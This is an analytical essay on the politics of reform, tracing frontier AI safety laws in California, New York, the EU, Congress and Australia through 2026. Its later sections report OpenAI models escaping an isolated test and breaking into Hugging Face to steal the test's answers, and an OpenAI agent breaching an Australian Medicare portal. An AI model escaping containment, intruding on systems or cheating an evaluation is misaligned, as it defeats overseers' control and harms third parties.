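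The United States also had strong reasons to act whatever others did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring Americans benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion. Had the country acted alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. Because the benefits so far exceeded the cost, it is hard to tell how much of the protocol's success was due to the trade limits. The limits probably mattered most for countries that used few CFCs and would otherwise have waited.

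The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases did not limit trade with non-members, and most uses of fossil fuels had no cheap replacement. Five months before governments agreed on the protocol, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 not to accept a treaty that would seriously harm the economy or that set no emissions limits for developing countries. Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate. Trade limits would have given outsiders a stronger reason to join, but might also have led large economies to retaliate, since fossil fuels affect nearly everything they trade.

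Even the ozone agreement needed correction. Emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery in 2018, but the episode shows that producers could still profit by cheating. Many substitutes for the banned chemicals were also powerful greenhouse gases. Members agreed in 2016 to reduce their use, and the US Senate approved that amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, a much more divided vote than in 1988.

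### Insulation and consent

All four methods made doing nothing less attractive to the people who could block a decision. Closures went ahead if Congress did nothing, a British minister without a plan could be taken to court, and countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost trade. After thalidomide, a senator who kept the drug bill in committee risked being blamed for the next disaster. A workable proposal also existed before the pressure arrived. Pressure is less useful without one, as with Social Security, where the deadline is approaching and Congress has not agreed on a plan.

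The base-closure lists and the carbon budgets also moved part of the decision away from elected politicians, which raises an objection about consent. In 1988 some members of Congress argued that the closure law abandoned their constitutional duty. A town that loses its base cannot vote out a commissioner, and its representative can vote against the list knowing the vote will change nothing. People who never had a real chance to stop a decision may feel free to reverse it later, which would make the reform less durable.

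The defence of these procedures is that elected politicians chose them in open votes. When the Supreme Court refused in 1994 to let courts review base closures, Justice Souter wrote that Congress had meant to "bind its hands". Congress also had to authorise each new series of rounds, so its consent was temporary. Reopening a base was rarely practical once the land had new owners, so the closures lasted. But members who disliked losing control could refuse another round, and have done so for two decades.

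British politicians agreed almost unanimously on an emissions target in 2008 but gave much less support to the measures needed to meet it. Politicians can reverse a carbon budget at any time before companies and households have made the investments it requires. Agreement on the measures may therefore matter more for long-term policies than for base closures. Rival parties agreed on the measures in the lasting American and Swedish pension reforms, but not on those in the German commission's plan.

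According to *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome* (Bennet, 2026), the Pentagon asked Congress in August 2026 for power to sell military property directly and spend the proceeds on priorities such as the Golden Dome missile defence system. The defence secretary would choose what to sell and give congressional committees at least 14 days' notice. No independent commission would review the choice, and members of Congress would have no list to reject. The power would expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew it.

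## What has happened to frontier AI safety bills

By early December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had enacted laws on the safety of the most capable AI models. The US Congress had enacted none, and had also failed several times to stop the states from legislating. The state laws mostly require developers to publish plans and report accidents. No bill that would let a state or the federal government stop a model has become law, although federal officials have used older powers to hold some models back.

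### Four recommendations

Suppose a company has just trained a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. People who want safety laws mostly recommend some mix of these measures:

- **Published safety plans and incident reports.** The company must say in advance how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. If the model escapes from a test, the company must tell the authorities within a fixed time.
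- **Outside testing.** People who don't work for the company test the model, or check that the company is following its own plan.
- **Government power to block or delay a model.** An agency can forbid the release until the safeguards are good enough. Some versions would also let it stop training.
- **An internationally agreed pace.** Governments limit how fast developers may improve their models, so that nobody loses ground by being careful.

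The burden on developers rises sharply down the list. A safety plan takes some staff time, while a three-month delay could make a company lose its lead. The measures also depend on each other, since an agency can't sensibly block a model without test results, and countries won't keep to a common pace unless they can check on one another.

### California's vetoed bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, more than any released model was known to have used at the time. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and pay for an independent audit every year.

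Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate this area instead. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, feared liability for what others did with their models. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". In August Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for such changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

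The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate passed it by 29 to 9. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, writing that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Overriding the veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received, and California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than forty years.

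### What changed in SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on rules for frontier models. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group published a report recommending that developers disclose their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders assess the risks. The group did not endorse any particular bill.

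Wiener already had a small bill, SB 53, before the legislature, and he rewrote it to follow much of this advice. A July draft also required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote. The table compares the bill Newsom vetoed with the one he signed.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
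| Safety plan | write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | the same |
| Duty to prevent harm | take reasonable care to avoid critical harm | none beyond following the company's own plan |
| Release | forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | allowed, with a published report |
| Shutdown | the developer must be able to switch the model off | no rule |
| Outside audits | every year from 2026 | none; the plan must say how the company uses outside assessors |
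| Incident reports | within 72 hours | within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Harm in question | mass casualties or $500 million in damage | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | protected | protected |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million. The state also lost any power over whether a company may release a model. The first recommendation, safety plans and incident reports, survived almost intact.

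The Senate gave SB 53 final approval in September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, almost the same margin as for the bill Governor Newsom had vetoed the year before. This time he signed, exactly a year after his veto, saying that the bill "strikes that balance" between protecting the public and letting the industry grow.

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 does not explain well why he signed SB 53. The new bill keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue test, so it concentrates even more on the largest companies, although it requires a state department to review the definitions every year. The removal of the costly duties probably mattered more. The leading developers had already promised to publish safety plans, so SB 53 mainly turned that promise into an obligation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the vote, and the other large developers fought it less hard than they had fought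 SB 1047. Newsom could also point to a report he had commissioned. All of this changed at once, so nobody can say which part was decisive.

### What New York cut

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored it. The bill prohibited companies from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have.

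Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, as New York governors often do. The changes removed the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models and replaced a threshold based on computing spending with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

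New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and the deal added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul said it built on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Companies had complained that each state would write different rules, and making New York's law a near-copy of SB 53 addressed much of that complaint.

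In both states the governor was the decisive veto player. The legislatures had passed stronger bills by wide margins, but the laws the governors signed no longer included the power to keep a model off the market.

### The EU's duties and a postponement

The EU's AI Act goes further than either state law. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the original text contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. Parliament added rules for them. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, partly to protect young European developers such as France's Mistral.

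The December 2023 compromise put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on a few. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted it unanimously in May. The negotiators had to finish before the European elections in June. The deal also gave the reluctant governments a code of practice that companies would help write.

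The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Most large developers signed the code of practice that explains how to meet the duties, but Meta refused.

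The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order evaluations by independent experts and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. So the EU has a version of the third recommendation in law, although it works mainly after a model is on sale.

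Another part of the Act has been postponed. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the rules until December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery. Critics said the delay rewarded industry pressure. The delay did not affect the duties on frontier models, which were already in force.

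### Britain's promised bill

Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. That July, the new government used the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, to repeat the aim of placing "requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". By spring 2026 it had still not sent Parliament a bill.

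UK ministers gave shifting reasons for delaying their AI bill. They first promised a consultation, then talked of a broader bill that would also settle a dispute over AI and copyright. Press reports in early 2025 said they did not want to be out of step with the new Trump administration. Meanwhile, developers let the government's AI Security Institute test their models voluntarily, which made a law seem less urgent. This is not a stalled reform in the sense used here, because nobody formally proposed a text and the delay came before any veto point in Parliament.

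### The ban that the Senate removed

Members of Congress have spent much of their effort on preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state AI laws. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and that slowing them down would help China.

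The tax bill used a special budget procedure, so it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. That procedure excludes measures with no real effect on the budget, so Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter, five-year ban with him and then abandoned the deal. Until Congress had passed national protections, she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens."

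On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Even Cruz voted to remove it once it was clear that he had lost. Republican governors and child-safety groups had campaigned against the ban alongside Democrats. Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill works when members must accept or reject the whole package, as with the base-closure lists. Here, senators could remove the ban with a single amendment, without voting against the tax bill.

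Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and gave up in early December. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. It also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. Only Congress could override state laws, so the order called for a bill to do so.

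### The bills of 2026

In 2026 sponsors began to offer safety rules and preemption together, so that each side would get something. Several other proposals were also before Congress.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provisions | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, from September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | a federal testing programme that developers must join before release; fines of at least $1 million a day | no floor vote; the sponsors were asking for one in September 2026 |
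| Great American AI Act, a draft of June 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | audits of the largest developers twice a year; a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, July 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan | a general framework for overseeing frontier AI | no House action before the election |
| "Kill switch" bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | a way for a person to switch an AI system off | no House action before the election |
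| Senate draft, September 2026 | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | a duty to prevent catastrophes; power to block a release; preemption | talks stopped before a committee vote |

The 269-page June draft would have frozen state laws, suspending rules like SB 53 in exchange for the audits that California had dropped. To give members another reason to support it, the draft also extended an expiring law on sharing information about cyberattacks until fiscal 2035 (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

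Unions and consumer groups objected to the three-year freeze on state laws (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The sponsors had a numbered bill the following month, and Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for frontier AI.

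The Senate draft was the most ambitious. Two of the senators helping to write it, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Cruz, had the most control over its schedule. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the terms that Reuters learned from aides. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could have blocked a model's release, and the company could have challenged the decision in court. The senators had not settled who would run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

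Cruz had already cancelled one committee meeting on the subject before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told them. He added that he was frustrated and that the committee could no longer vote before the November election. Cruz could have called a committee vote with Republican support alone, but the bill would later have needed 60 votes on the Senate floor, including several from Democrats.

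The obstacle in the House was its leadership. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled there would be no action before a six-week recess. Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "HOAX". Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the sponsors of S. 2938, told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", but they could not schedule a vote themselves.

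Johnson and Trump openly opposed new rules. Cruz and Klobuchar both wanted a bill but could not agree on one. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Developers ask for a slower pace

The companies' position had changed a lot since SB 1047. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,134 signatures (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They worried that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors, might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

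The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. According to the statement, each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem. A signatory that slowed down while its rivals did not would lose business and achieve little.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had signed the letter, and on 12 September he went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he proposed that each developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then try to reach agreement with China and other authoritarian states. The four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful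 CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026).

Amodei's company was then ahead of its competitors and about to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. At the White House on 29 September, the developers signed a voluntary accord with no legal force.

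*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out what a law should contain. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally, and admit outside auditors and resident evaluators. The government could block a release or a training run through a defined procedure. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. An agency would hold back any model that had crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

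Suppose each model takes 90 days to build with the help of the one before. Without a wait, a company could produce about four generations a year. With a 60-day wait it could produce about 2.4, and with a 90-day wait about two. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older model during the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which in this example allows 3.5 generations a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, interpreted the gap between this wait and the longer one Anthropic wants for everyone as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The employees' statement would also lead us to expect this gap, since a company can't take on alone the delay it wants everyone to accept.

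Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay on the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that they gave the government no role in enforcing these limits.

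David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the large firms they are supposed to restrain. He argued that auditing and testing are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small developers can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 40%.

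California and New York avoid most of this problem by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and a federal law could do the same. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. An exemption that satisfied Sacks would leave those models outside the law, which was Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had not passed a frontier AI safety law.

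### Blocking and suing without a new law

Meanwhile, the federal government had been holding models back without the powers that Amodei wants Congress to create. In the early summer of 2026, the Trump administration used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend both models for several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers.

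Few published rules governed these decisions, which is why Amodei asks for a defined procedure. The decisions also suggest that the administration does not oppose all regulation. Trump's officials were willing to stop a model they judged dangerous, but Trump resisted a law that would bind both developers and those officials.

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack that July, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A state can sue without a legislative majority, and it can sue over conduct that a reporting law would only require a company to describe. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and the court may take years to decide this one.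 The case also makes federal preemption more important, because a federal law that limited developers' liability could weaken such suits.

### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. They plan a large number of AI bills, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). AI has also become an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader. In a letter to the two candidates, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked for a plan on the first day that would include outside evaluation and possibly a ban on recursive self-improvement.

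Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation and legal liability for developers. He would also create a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The plan would make outside testing, which California and New York both left out of their laws, central to the federal agenda.

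The new majority will control which bills reach the floor, so Johnson will no longer be able to block one by refusing to schedule it. The majority will still need at least four Republican senators to end debate on a bill under present Senate rules, and at least 11 to override a veto by Trump.

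## Which obstacles apply to which AI safety recommendations

The governors of California and New York accepted requirements that developers publish safety plans but refused to approve powers to keep a model off the market. The four main recommendations therefore seem to face different obstacles. The table rates how much each obstacle hinders each recommendation in the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

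| Recommendation | Veto players who object | Concentrated costs | Coordination between states and countries | Low salience | Dispute over the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | few | low | low | low | low |
| Outside testing | some | medium | medium | medium | medium |
| Power to block or delay a model | many | high | medium | high | high |
| Internationally agreed pace | most | high, but rivals share them | high | high | high |

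Every federal bill goes through the same veto points, so the table rates each measure by how many of the people who control those points object to it.

### Objections at the veto points

Safety plans and incident reports have the fewest opponents. The Trump administration mostly objects that state rules differ and are burdensome, which a single federal reporting requirement would partly address.

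Neither state law requires outside testing, but the resistance seems to be aimed more at compulsion than at testing. Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The audits are to be independent, and Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

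Powers to block a model have more opponents, including both governors and Speaker Johnson. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and predicted that it would outdo the industrial revolution (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). His own officials had held back several models that summer, so his objection may be to a law that binds the president as well as the companies.

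An agreed pace needs consent from the most parties. A treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators who vote, and each foreign government can decline to join. The president also decides whether talks begin, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal in October.

### Companies on both sides

Outside testing burdens a developer more than a safety plan does, because testers need access to unreleased models, which companies guard closely. Blocking a model's release can be a far greater burden than either. If a new model would bring in $500 million a month, a three-month delay would cost its developer $1.5 billion in revenue, or 1,500 times California's maximum fine for a violation.

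An agreed pace of development would also delay a leading developer's sales, but the developer may mind this less than a block on its own model because its rivals would have to wait too. That would not help chip makers, who would probably sell fewer chips if development slowed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have both played down fears of runaway AI.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government. About half of the $37 million they have spent since the start of 2024 came in 2026. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold,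 2026).

Anthropic, which wants a federal safety law, spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. These totals don't show what the companies asked for, because the lobbying reports also cover data centres, export controls and government contracts.

Election spending shows the split more clearly. Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, took opposite sides. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million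 on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses a slightly lower total of $21.3 million and finds that the race took over 40% of the two networks' spending on primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters want regulation.

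Leading the Future did no better in November. Its most expensive competitive race was for the Senate in South Carolina, where its committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, who lost. Most Republicans whom either network backed also lost, but Democrats did well that night for many other reasons. The threat of such spending could still deter legislators. Jamie Whitten stopped the FDA's limits on farm antibiotics by threatening the agency's budget, without having to cut it, and a legislator who remembers the attack on Bores may prefer to leave AI bills alone. But a network whose spending has achieved little is less frightening, and Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign, from a fund that began at around $100 million.

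Some money supports AI regulation, including Public First's $15 million for Bores. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The costs of AI rules are concentrated, as they were in Slaughter's antibiotics fight, where nearly 88% of the lobbying reports came from opponents of regulation. But some of the companies that would bear the costs of AI rules are asking for the rules.

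### Why a developer might ask for rules

David Sacks calls this regulatory capture. Companies seeking to limit competition would be expected to favour rules with high fixed costs, which small rivals can't afford, and to want compliance to protect them from state laws and lawsuits. Amodei's plan fits this only in part. Its audits and resident evaluators would cost a small company proportionally more, but Amodei opposes protecting compliant companies from state laws or lawsuits.

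The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is harder to judge. Only companies with a frontier model would have to wait before using it to build the next one, so companies behind them would not be delayed. But slowing everyone down equally could also preserve a lead. If everyone worked at half speed, a competitor three months behind would need six months to reach the leader's present position.

A prisoner's dilemma explains a company's request for regulation equally well. A company that believes the risks are serious but would lose ground by slowing down alone should ask for a rule that binds its rivals, and so should a company that only wants to look responsible. A company's behaviour when a specific bill is close to passing would be better evidence of its motives than its essays. A sincere company should keep supporting the bill after the sponsors remove the parts that favour large firms, such as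 preemption.

A rule can be good even if companies support it out of self-interest. DuPont accepted limits on CFCs partly because it expected to sell the replacements, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small developers and having officials rather than companies write the testing standards.

Campaign money could create a different obstacle by turning AI into a party issue. Pro-industry groups spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*. AI-sceptical groups spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. A safety bill needs Republican votes in the Senate, and those are harder to win if the issue becomes associated with Democrats.

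### Coordination between states and countries

Safety plans need little coordination between governments because a developer can write one plan and publish it for every government that asks for one. New York also kept its requirements close to California's by copying most of that state's law.

Testing requires more agreement between governments. If five governments each required their own four-week test, one after another, a model's release would be delayed by 20 weeks. If they accepted each other's results, the delay would be four weeks. They would first have to agree on who is qualified to test and what counts as passing, much as EU countries would have to agree on a common time before ending their clock changes.

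A government can block a model at home without other countries' help, but its companies and citizens then lack a tool that people elsewhere can use. A block on American developers also gives foreign ones time to catch up. This argument against blocking is strongest in the United States because its developers are ahead. An international agreement on the pace of AI development depends entirely on coordination, since a government that slowed its own companies while others carried on would gain little safety. Once in force, the agreement would also be a prisoner's dilemma, because each country could gain by secretly breaking it.

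### Support without priority

Polls from the autumn of 2026 show broad support for AI regulation. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 66% of Americans want more regulation and 12% want less. Support for more regulation was 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 62% among frequent AI users. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults AP-NORC surveyed in late September said AI was developing too quickly.

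Most people who want more AI regulation don't put AI among their top five issues. Navigator Research also asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, and 21% included AI, level with crime and taxes but well behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). Even if everyone who chose AI wanted more regulation, they would be only about a third of those who want it. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's October survey.

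However, AI's salience is rising fast. The share of Navigator's respondents who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October.

Much of that attention is about data centres. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes opposition to them as a factor in several key races. Anger about a local data centre gives legislators a reason to vote against data centres, but that doesn't get AI models tested. When Navigator Research asked people for their two main worries about AI, 44% chose safety and security, more than chose any other subject. But that answer combined scams and cyberattacks with weapons and threats to humanity, so it doesn't show how many people had frontier risks in mind.

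Low salience matters least for safety plans. They passed in two states without much public pressure because few people opposed them. It matters most for blocking powers and an agreed pace, because politicians would have to fear voters more than they fear the strong opponents of these measures. Even if voters cared more, neither party is well placed to win votes on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted Republicans more, while 39% said neither party could do a good job.

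Outside testing may have an advantage here. When Navigator asked respondents whom they trust most to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts and 33% chose a new federal agency. Jacobs and Matthews found, by contrast, that giving budget decisions to non-partisan officials barely increased people's willingness to pay a tax. People may trust experts more on a technical subject than on spending, or they may only prefer experts to the other options in the poll.

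### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and in July OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. These incidents might have served as focusing events, but by early December neither the US Congress nor Australia's parliament had passed a law in response.

California sued over the Hugging Face attack, but the September Senate draft never reached a committee vote. The voluntary accord came about two months after the attack. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and police yourselves. An accord like this can weaken the case for a law, because politicians can say they have acted.

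Australia went further on 10 November, when its government announced an AI safety regulator, which ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes as a response to the Medicare breach. The regulator could impose large penalties on companies that break safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Developers would also have to assess risks and keep publishing their safety frameworks, White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. A government review recommended considering a crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model, which would be similar to the duty of reasonable care in the bill that Newsom vetoed but would carry criminal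 penalties.

Australia was already planning some of this before the breach. A September consultation paper proposed incident reporting for companies that train frontier models, and the government intends to legislate in early 2027, according to *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026). The breach probably made the plan stricter and easier to defend. The governing Labor party doesn't control the Senate, so the bill will need votes from another party.

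Australia has no large frontier developer, so the costs of frontier AI safety rules would fall mostly on foreign companies. In the United States, they would fall on some of the country's most valuable firms, which can argue that the rules help China.

The incidents also gave legislators less reason to act than thalidomide did. Nobody died, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, so it lacked the suddenness that Birkland considers essential to a focusing event. In the United States, party leaders had already taken positions on AI rules, as they had on gun control before Sandy Hook.

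California's reporting duty was in force when the Medicare breach happened, but OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia. Reports under the law go to Californian officials, and its definition of a serious incident centres on deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers. An intrusion into a foreign government's website probably falls outside that definition. So even incident reporting, the recommendation with the lowest obstacles, can pass in a form that doesn't cover the kind of incident that has already occurred.

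### How much evidence is enough

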